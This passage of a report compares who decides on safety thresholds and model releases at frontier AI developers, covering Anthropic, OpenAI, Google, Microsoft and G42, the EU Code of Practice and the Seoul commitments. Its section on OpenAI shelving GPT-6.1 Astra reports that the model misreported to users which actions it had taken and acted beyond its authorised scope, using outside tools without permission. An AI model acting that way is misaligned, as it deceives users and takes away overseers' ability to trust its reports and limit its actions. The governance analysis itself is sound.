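# Who decides on AI safety thresholds and releases at Chinese, Gulf and Korean developers

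## What a safety decision is and who can hold it

Frontier AI developers are the companies and institutes that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or help a criminal break into computer networks. Since 2023, a number of developers have responded to these risks with written promises, usually in a safety framework, which is a published policy on how a developer tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a framework, none of them Chinese, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine are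 American, counting Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory. The others are Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi.

A safety determination is someone's declaration, after reading the test results, that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, that its safeguards are good enough, or that it may be released. It is surprisingly hard to find out who makes these determinations. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Ten of the twelve developers earned at least half marks for describing how they make go/no-go decisions, but the researchers found it unclear, across most of the industry, who has the final decision or a veto.

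### Five decisions that look like one

Talk of "the safety decision" runs together at least five decisions, and a company can put each of them in different hands.

In the simplest case, a number settles whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Magic, a US start-up that builds coding models, wrote a trigger of 50% accuracy on a public coding benchmark into its framework, and its engineers must tell the leadership and the board of directors at once if they see a model pass it. Few thresholds work that way. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which has to be settled more by argument than by a benchmark. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) calls for thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. But it also acknowledges that no set of tests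 is likely to catch every risk reliably, so assessors must also weigh expert forecasts and odd findings from exploratory work. Those assessors therefore have discretion, and how firmly a threshold holds depends on them.

A developer may still release a model that is over the threshold if its safeguards work, so someone must judge whether they do. This judgment is separate from the finding that the model is over the threshold, and in some ways less certain, because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do and users may find ways around the filters. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that offered proof, in its framework, that its safeguards against misuse would meet its own standard; the best score on that criterion was 25%.

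Release approval, the decision to give users access to a model or to publish its weights, depends on more than how dangerous the model is. Microsoft's executive officers receive a recommendation that must include, among other things, an argument that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) pointed out that xAI's August 2025 framework similarly allowed that a model's expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. This is defensible, since a model that helps defenders more than attackers may be worth releasing. But it means that a correct finding of danger does not by itself stop a release, and that the person who weighs the benefits needs closer oversight than the person who runs the tests.

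Companies can also waive a rule by making an exception for one model or by rewriting the framework. Rewriting is common. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Many changes are sensible corrections, but Stelling and colleagues found some that weakened a commitment without clear justification. Control over amendments matters as much as control over findings, because an executive who can raise a threshold doesn't need to dispute that a model crossed it. At Magic, only the board of directors can amend the framework, with input from outside advisers. In California, Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish any material change, and their reasons for it, within 30 days.

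The last of the five decisions comes after release, when new evidence suggests that a model must be restricted or withdrawn. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the obstacles are mainly the developer's own reluctance and angry customers. If the weights are public, restricting or withdrawing the model is nearly impossible, because nobody can recall an open-sourced model and users may be able to remove its safeguards, as the UK government has noted. A developer that publishes weights therefore in effect makes the release and withdrawal decisions at the same time, with the same evidence.

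### Preparing, advising, deciding, overruling, auditing

Each decision can involve several roles. In Amazon's framework, which METR excerpts, the team that runs the evaluations prepares the evidence and reports any result above a threshold to the company's lawyers, its head of security and the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model. Amazon's top executives then approve the safeguards, and review the tests of those safeguards when they decide whether to launch. The same people therefore make two of the five decisions.

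Groups that advise on a release can be mistaken for those that decide it. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a multidisciplinary group reviews the remaining risk where needed, and then "a leadership team" approves the release, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. The Future of Life Institute could not establish who sits on that team. Cohere is clearer about who decides, because its chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final authority to determine that a product is safe and ready for customers. Someone who delegates a power can normally take it back, so the chief executive can presumably still override the chief scientist, though the framework doesn't mention this.

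An override is the power of a higher person or body to set aside a safety body's finding. It can add a check on releases, as when a board of directors can stop a launch that management has approved. It can also remove one, as when a chief executive can launch a model that the safety committee wanted to hold. Either arrangement can be called "oversight" or "final decision", so the label alone is little help in telling them apart.

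Auditors do their work after a model is released, so they cannot hold it back, but they can check whether the others involved did what the framework promised. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and Microsoft scored highest, with 50%.

### The allocation in Measure 8.1 of the EU Code

The European Union has the fullest official scheme for dividing up these tasks. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced models on the EU market, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, covers severe risks. Its drafters assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would fall under it.

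Measure 8.1 of the Code names four responsibilities. It also describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient if a company adopts all of it:

| Responsibility | What the holder does | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees the company's risk processes and measures | A committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
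| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the risky work, such as the head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Supports and checks the risk processes, and conducts risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who has no responsibility for research or product |
| Assurance | Tells the supervisory board or independent body whether the processes are adequate | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or sub-committee, with internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones |

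This approach comes from banking and other regulated industries. The executives who create a risk must take responsibility for it, because they can reduce it, and a colleague who isn't responsible for shipping products monitors them. Smaller companies face lighter requirements. For instance, one supervisory board member may handle oversight instead of a committee.

The scheme does not fully cover the roles above. Support and monitoring covers the preparation of evidence and much of the advice, and assurance is audit. Oversight is closest to overruling, but Measure 8.1 gives the overseers no express power to reverse anything, and it does not assign the decision itself. Under Measure 4.2, "signatories" may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, and a signatory is a whole company. The company must describe how it made the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office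 (Measure 7.2), but the public may see only a summary of that report or nothing at all. A firm could fill every box in the table and still leave each release decision to its chief executive. California's Senate Bill 53 is looser still, because it only requires large developers to describe their "internal governance practices".

The Code is only a point of comparison for Chinese, Gulf and Korean companies. Signing is voluntary, and as of September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed no developer from these regions. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Companies that sell advanced models in the EU without signing must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

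### Boards of directors and committees called boards

Company law places a board of directors over management. Shareholders, or a single owner, choose the directors, who owe legal duties to the company. The board typically appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. An internal committee can be called a "board" without any of these features. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board, for example, consisted of four executives when G42 published its framework. The accurate term for such a body is a management committee, a standing group of executives who review or decide safety matters and answer to the chief executive.

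Members of a management committee know the models and can meet at short notice, whereas directors may consider the subject only a few times a year and depend on what managers choose to show them. Magic's framework, for example, provides for a quarterly report to its directors. A management committee is in a weaker position when it wants to hold back a model that the chief executive has promised to customers. The chief executive probably appointed the members to their jobs, influences their pay and can reassign them. They may still refuse to release the model, and a wise chief executive might want people who do, but nothing in the structure protects them as well as a director whom the chief executive cannot remove is protected.

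Where one family, founder or government controls most of the votes, that shareholder chooses the directors, so a board override that looks independent may really be the owner's decision. To judge any safety body, whatever it is called, readers need to know who appoints, pays and can dismiss its members.

Commitment 8 of the Code addresses part of the problem. It keeps the monitoring executive out of research and product work, and requires signatories to give people with safety duties suitable staff, money, information and computing power. It also lists incentives and "sufficient independence" for risk staff among the signs of a healthy culture. It contains no rule on who may dismiss the monitoring executive.

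### What the Seoul signatories promised

Several of the Chinese, Gulf and Korean developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text called the Seoul commitments here. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, that sixteen organisations had agreed to it. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, preserves the wording in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

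The companies that signed the Seoul text promised very little on internal accountability. Paragraph VI, a single sentence, commits them to "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. It does not mention directors, a veto, an audit or any separation between those who build models and those who judge them. A company could satisfy it by putting its head of product in charge of safety. The Seoul text also omits more demanding options that the UK government had offered companies seven months earlier, namely board sign-off for the policy, named individuals who answer for key decisions, and separate roles within risk management.

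The promises about outsiders are somewhat stronger. Signatories agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They agreed to share more with "trusted actors", including their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered), as appropriate. They also agreed to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in assessing their models.

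The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added further names on 7 February 2025. They were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025), a news service on regulation. That brought the total to twenty, seven of them from the three regions. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracked which had published a framework, with this result at the end of 2025:

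| Signatory | Home | Signed | Safety framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (also Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | None |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Published |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Published |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | One for on-device AI only |

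DeepSeek and Alibaba of China and LG, Kakao and SK Telecom of South Korea did not sign in either round. The table includes two full frameworks, from G42 and Naver. Stelling and colleagues gave G42's 38% for risk governance, second to Anthropic's 49%, and Naver's 18%, just under the median of 20%. These scores rate only what the companies wrote down, so they are not evidence that anyone at G42 has ever stopped a model.

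### Six questions for each company

Titles and organisation charts differ too much between Hangzhou, Abu Dhabi and Seoul for a direct comparison, but the same six questions apply everywhere.

1. Who assesses? The answer should identify the people who run the tests and write up the results, and show whether they report to the team that built the model.
2. Who decides? A company may have one answer for thresholds and another for releases, or a single person for all five decisions.
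3. Who can overrule the deciders? Candidates include the chief executive, the board of directors, a controlling shareholder and the state, and some of them may be able to block a release but not to force one.
4. Who appoints the deciders? Pay and dismissal belong under the same heading.
5. Who outside the company learns of the decision? A regulator may receive a full file while the public gets a paragraph, or nothing.
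6. What happens when they disagree? Frameworks tend to describe the path on which everyone concurs. The harder case is an assessor who objects and a chief executive who wants to launch on Thursday, and there the answer turns on whether the launch waits while someone else settles the dispute.

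## United States: safety officers, advisory groups and boards at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's chief executive can decide alone that a model is safe enough to release, while Anthropic's decides with a safety officer. At Microsoft, executive officers decide, and Google does not disclose who does. All four companies have staff who look for reasons to hold a model back, and the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI have some power to intervene. A chief executive who wanted to launch despite safety staff's objections would face quite different obstacles at each company, but it is not clear that the objections would be enough to stop the launch at any of them.

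### Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, sets out the procedure. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, then colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on it. The draft goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it.

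Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for each new model, so a launch can easily fall between two reports. The officer must separately approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions", and Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The determination belongs to both the officer and the chief executive, so the natural reading is that either can block it, but the policy has no explicit rule for a disagreement between them.

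The officer's independence is also hard to judge, because the policy refers only to "a designated member of staff" and sets no rule on who designates that person, how long they serve or who can remove them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. The 2026 policy does not name the holder. A co-founder is probably harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. But a chief science officer has a professional stake in the models under review, and the EU Code's model arrangement calls for a monitoring executive with no responsibility for research.

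Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and said it had tried to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees were to elect a majority of the directors within four years. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer must "promptly" send both bodies their decision, the Risk Report and the internal feedback on it. The feedback is useful because it shows directors what the company's staff objected to, but the policy provides no waiting period in which they could act on it before a launch.

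Both bodies must approve the Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds relatively little danger, given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Any developer in a race will find it tempting, so there is a good case for having someone other than management make the decision. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the trigger as a decision based "partly" on marginal risk. The wording in version 3.4 is narrower, and someone must judge whether the role was a major one, but Anthropic doesn't specify who. In practice it will probably be the chief executive and the officer, since they know why they decided to proceed.

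Since version 3.2, introduced in April 2026, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A critical review could therefore easily appear after customers have started using the model. Anthropic says it will try to work towards reviews that finish before the board and the trust consider the report. If the trust makes no request, an outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important.

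Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must receive the full report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board also gets a quarterly update on such complaints, whether or not the company has found them justified.

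### What version 3 changed

Under the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic's directors were supposed to approve the evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this in October 2024, saying that its best tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them. That is a reasonable argument, and directors probably wouldn't have been good judges of technical tests such as virology benchmarks. But management now chooses the tests as well as interpreting the results.

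Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, loosened the rules that bind the company's decision-makers. Until then, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under the May 2025 version, a model had either to be far enough below the capability thresholds or to have the stronger safeguards they required. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place at once, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

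Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay in two scenarios, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies.

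This gives the chief executive and the officer more discretion than they had. They used to have to show that a model's safeguards met a standard the company had set beforehand. Now they must explain whether the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits", and they can count many things as benefits, including staying at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing the rewrite that it also wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The Risk Reports do require it to publish its reasoning, which lets outsiders dispute it, but it is much harder for them to show that the company broke a rule.

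The old thresholds were already becoming difficult to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", which makes the result depend more on who does the assessing.

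Directors have more control over the text of the policy. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. This prevents a chief executive from quietly raising a threshold just before a launch. It doesn't guarantee strict rules, since the board presumably approved the version that widened management's discretion.

### OpenAI: a group that advises and a chief executive who decides

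OpenAI has a more detailed advisory procedure and more explicitly allows its chief executive to disregard the advice. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, contains the main rules. Before a launch, engineers run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", in which, for example, human experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour or outsiders run laboratory studies.

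If the model has reached the threshold that OpenAI calls "High", the group receives a second report, on the safeguards. It may then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is reasonable in a fast-moving company, but it also hints that the company's convenience counts in the review.

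Every recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to deploy. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group's participation. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", meaning it can't hold up a launch by withholding its advice.

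Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, for one-year terms. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI designed the rotation to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The chair at the time was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. Short terms may well bring in such perspectives, but they also allow a chief executive who is tired of a member's objections to simply wait for the term to end. The Safety Advisory Group is therefore a management committee, and mostly advisory. Under the framework, it has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

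OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee has the right to see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports from management. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the power of reversal to the board as a whole, though people often attribute it to the committee. The difference could matter when a launch is days away and the committee has to persuade the other directors first. The committee has since gained further powers outside the framework. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require further safeguards or halt a release.

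Under OpenAI's first framework, introduced in 2023, the advisory group was to send its recommendations to both the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board, according to The Edge Singapore. Altman and his team could decide on a release, and the board could reverse their decision. Under the 2025 version, the recommendations go to leadership, while the committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for more, so directors may miss a warning if they don't ask for it.

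OpenAI has also controlled its rules less firmly than Anthropic has. It announced in its 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* that the Safety and Security Committee would approve its framework for model launches. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, however, amendments go through the same process as launches. The advisory group reviews them and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. On paper, the person who decides whether a model may be released can therefore also change the threshold, though the board can reverse the change.

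OpenAI and Anthropic also treat competitors' behaviour differently. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first assess that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These limits are substantive, and in some ways clearer than Anthropic's, but they don't include approval by the directors, which Anthropic requires when a similar argument plays a major role.

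### What the 2026 Frontier Governance Framework added

OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU Code. It leaves the decision process unchanged and refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that puts the chief executive in charge of deployment.

Some of the wording is stricter. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. It must also document why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A promise in a document that the law requires is probably harder to ignore than one in a voluntary policy. However, OpenAI does not say here who decides whether a risk is acceptable. If the older appendix applies, it is again the chief executive.

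OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's models in the EU, and its board of directors oversees severe risks "for EU purposes", which fills the oversight role described in the Code. OpenAI doesn't explain who appoints the Irish directors or whether they could keep a model out of Europe against head office's wishes. Parent companies usually choose their subsidiaries' directors, so the Irish board's independence would need some evidence.

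Material changes to this second framework go to the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Presenting a change for oversight is a weaker duty than seeking approval, and it falls short of what the company announced in 2024.

### Google's unnamed function and Microsoft's executive officers

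Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. Once a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, Google may normally offer it to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" determines that the remaining risk is acceptable. The same rule applies to high-risk internal uses, such as automated AI research, once a model crosses the thresholds for that kind of risk. Version 3.0, from September 2025, used the same phrase without explaining what the function was.

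In version 3.1, Google added a section on governance, with a one-paragraph description of its internal structure. Google calls the structure "well-established and comprehensive", and mentions clearly defined responsibilities at all levels and legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". It doesn't disclose who makes the final decision when a case is escalated. That might be a committee inside Google DeepMind, the laboratory's chief executive, Google's chief executive or the board of Alphabet, the parent company. The old phrase didn't identify who decides either.

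The reviewers, whoever they are, have a good deal of discretion. They can allow a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, without the usual capability assessment, even if the model has reached a threshold. In judging the remaining risk of misuse, Google may take into account that a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't promise higher-level approval when it does so. Google acknowledges that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis". Version 3.1 also gave the reviewers more to do by adding lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

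OpenAI names its advisory group and explains that management can ignore it. Because OpenAI has published this arrangement, outsiders can criticise it. They cannot tell whether the people who approve Google's models also have to meet the launch dates. Google might reply that naming committees proves little, which OpenAI's example partly supports, and that a company of its size reorganises its committees too often to list them in a public policy.

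Microsoft, which also owns a stake in G42, describes its decision process more briefly than Anthropic or OpenAI and more clearly than Google. Its executive officers make the final decision on deploying a model, based on the recommendation described earlier, which weighs benefits against risks. Microsoft presents this as a management decision. These executives probably have commercial reasons to find the benefits persuasive.

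### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) broke the news in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

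Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the public judgement, telling Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was not reliable enough to release safely. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment, which is how well a model keeps to what people want from it. The first was deception, as the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had and had not taken. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue with a task without asking for permission, and would sometimes use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, likewise described poorer results on two evaluations, which tested whether the model kept within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions.

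It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it, but the *Preparedness Framework* assigns go/no-go decisions to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Altman may have made the decision himself or delegated it to Jain or another executive, but OpenAI is not known to have said which. It is also not known whether the Safety Advisory Group made a formal recommendation, or whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the case or heard about it before the press did.

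The *Preparedness Framework* may not have governed the decision. It sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not for a tendency to mislead users or exceed instructions. That tendency matters later, when safeguards are assessed, because OpenAI may rely on a model's good behaviour as one safeguard against a dangerous capability, and signs of deception would undermine it. The advisory group could therefore have found the safeguards insufficient under the framework's usual process. Alternatively, OpenAI may have applied a separate, unpublished product standard, in which case the published account of who decides may not apply.

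The size of the failure also remained private. Jain described the direction of the results, but without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders cannot judge whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results. OpenAI's disclosure rules concern "major deployments", for which it promises an account of its tests and its reasons for deploying the model. It has made no equivalent promise for models it shelves, although employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

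Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for what looked like a unilateral decision to scrap the model, and noted that it had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. But Jackson objected that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. This objection applies even if OpenAI decided well, because a company that can shelve a model on its own authority can usually release one too, and the next case may involve a more valuable model or a closer competitor.

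The episode is good evidence that safety staff's findings can change a launch at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that those staff can bind the chief executive, since there is no public sign that Altman wanted to go ahead. OpenAI could also limit its losses by turning to future models, which it said it would concentrate on making safer and which it expected to be more capable than the one it was giving up.

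### If the chief executive wants to launch anyway

If safety staff object and the chief executive insists on going ahead, OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to overrule the Safety Advisory Group immediately. The group's reasoning would remain on file, employees could ask for a summary of its recommendation, and the directors could reverse the decision if they heard of it in time. At Anthropic, the chief executive would apparently need the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree, which is a stronger check. But if the chief executive can also choose a new officer, they could replace one who refuses.

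The boards of both companies can bind their chief executives and ultimately dismiss them, but in an ordinary week it matters more what happens if directors do nothing. Under most of these rules the launch goes ahead unless they step in, so a board that fails to act because it is busy, badly informed or inclined to trust management has in effect approved it. Under Anthropic's rule on marginal risk, however, the company may not proceed on that argument until the board and the trust have both approved. This is the only case in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google frameworks where inaction by directors stops a model.

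Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, and limits it to procedure. The reviewers would presumably notice if the chief executive had launched a model without the officer's approval or had failed to inform the trust, but they would not assess whether the chief executive and the officer had misjudged a danger.

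## G42: the governance board and the committees that followed it

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose companies build AI models and apply them in fields such as healthcare and energy, has published two different accounts of who controls its riskiest AI. In February 2025 it put four executives in charge of overseeing its most capable models, without any clear power to stop one. In October 2025 it described three committees and a specialist team, several of which can block a project. On paper, this gives safety staff considerably more authority. But their powers overlap, business leaders can ask for exceptions, and G42 does not explain in either account what happens if the chief executive wants to launch a model that a committee has rejected.

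### The four executives of February 2025

G42 released its safety framework on 6 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. On the same day, G42 (2025) announced a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee compliance, risk assessments and the safeguards on its models. METR and SaferAI had helped with the framework. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, disclosed their organisation's role in writing the framework when they scored it. Their assessment is useful because it quotes the text at length, but it is not independent of SaferAI's work on the framework.

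Seats on G42's governance board came with four jobs: general counsel, head of technology risk, head of responsible AI and chief responsible AI officer. Whoever appointed people to those jobs therefore also chose the board's members. Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, led the board, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). The Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad reported that Alexander Trafton was the head of technology risk.

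The trade magazine Intelligent CIO Middle East described Jackson as both G42's chief responsible AI officer and the chief executive of Inception, a G42 company that co-developed the Jais family of Arabic language models. Inception also housed G42's Safety Evaluation Suite, the tests behind a public leaderboard of models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Jackson therefore led the governance board while running a business whose models the board might have to restrict. Someone in that position understands the models and can get a problem fixed quickly. But the EU Code's suggested arrangement would keep such a person out of the monitoring role, and the head of technology risk and the general counsel were probably better placed to object.

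G42 listed four duties for the board, which METR reproduces, and said the list was not exhaustive. The board had to ensure that the framework was well designed and working, and propose updates. It also had to routinely review the most capable models for compliance. The third duty was to investigate reports of possible breaches and pass serious ones to G42's Executive Leadership Committee, and the fourth was to draw up a plan for responding to incidents.

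G42 also promised detailed internal reports on its capability tests, at least every six months for its most advanced models. The governance board and the Executive Leadership Committee both receive the results, so senior executives don't have to wait for the board to warn them of a problem. The executives can also judge the evidence themselves, and G42 didn't promise that they would defer to the board's judgment.

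### Whether the governance board could block a release

The framework sets two capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or help design far more damaging ones. It crosses the second if it could automate powerful cyberattacks that could cause critical damage. Before a model reaches either threshold, G42 must have the second of its four levels of protection in place, with safeguards that stop even a determined user from reliably misusing the model and security that makes theft of the weights highly unlikely. G42 must restrict deployment if the safeguards fall short, and pause further development of the model if the security does.

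These rules bind the company as a whole, and G42 did not clearly make the governance board responsible for applying them. The board "shall oversee all frontier model operations", which includes reviewing safety protocols, risk assessments and "escalation decisions". When Stelling and colleagues looked for how G42 makes go/no-go decisions, they quoted the restrict-or-pause rule and some rules on testing, but no power of the board. When they looked for people who could challenge management, they wrote that the board "can be assumed" to do so. None of the provisions they or METR quote lets the board block a release. The most reasonable reading is that the board could review a model and escalate its concerns, and that someone else made the decision.

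The board arguably has an implied power to stop a launch, because its list of duties is open-ended and a chief executive would find it hard to ignore a general counsel who warned that the launch would break a published commitment. However, G42 could probably meet a requirement to restrict deployment by limiting a dangerous model to selected customers, so even a finding that the safeguards were inadequate wouldn't necessarily keep the model off the market.

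The assessors also have much discretion over whether a model has crossed a threshold. G42 starts with public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for cyberattacks. If these can't rule out a dangerous ability, it runs deeper tests, in which staff try to draw out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. They may test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language. But G42 set no scores that would require deeper tests or put a model over the threshold.

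G42 can also avoid much of this work by relying on someone else's. If its model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that an evaluation has placed definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. The rule is efficient for a company whose models are weaker than those of the leading laboratories, and the presumption is probably right in most cases. But the real safety determination may then be one that another company made about a different model. Someone at G42 must also choose the relevant benchmarks, and that choice could matter a lot for the specialised biology models the framework also covers.

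Senior executives control G42's thresholds. The governance board proposes changes to the framework, and the Executive Leadership Committee approves them. Once a model reaches a threshold, G42 has to write a more advanced threshold with stronger protections. The executives would therefore be deciding how dangerous the next model may be when they already had a valuable model to sell. At Anthropic and Magic, the board of directors approves changes to the framework.

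### The committees of October 2025

Eight months later, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) set out a larger structure that covers all of the group's AI, not only its most capable models. The Responsible AI Executive Council sits at the top and draws its authority from the group's chief executive, Peng Xiao. The council sets priorities, oversees the staff who work on responsible AI and gives final approval to their policies. It has no explicit role in approving individual models. G42 wrote that the council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet begun its regular work. A summary of the framework on G42's website had scheduled the initial set-up of governance for the first six months, but that schedule may not have covered the council, which belongs to a wider programme.

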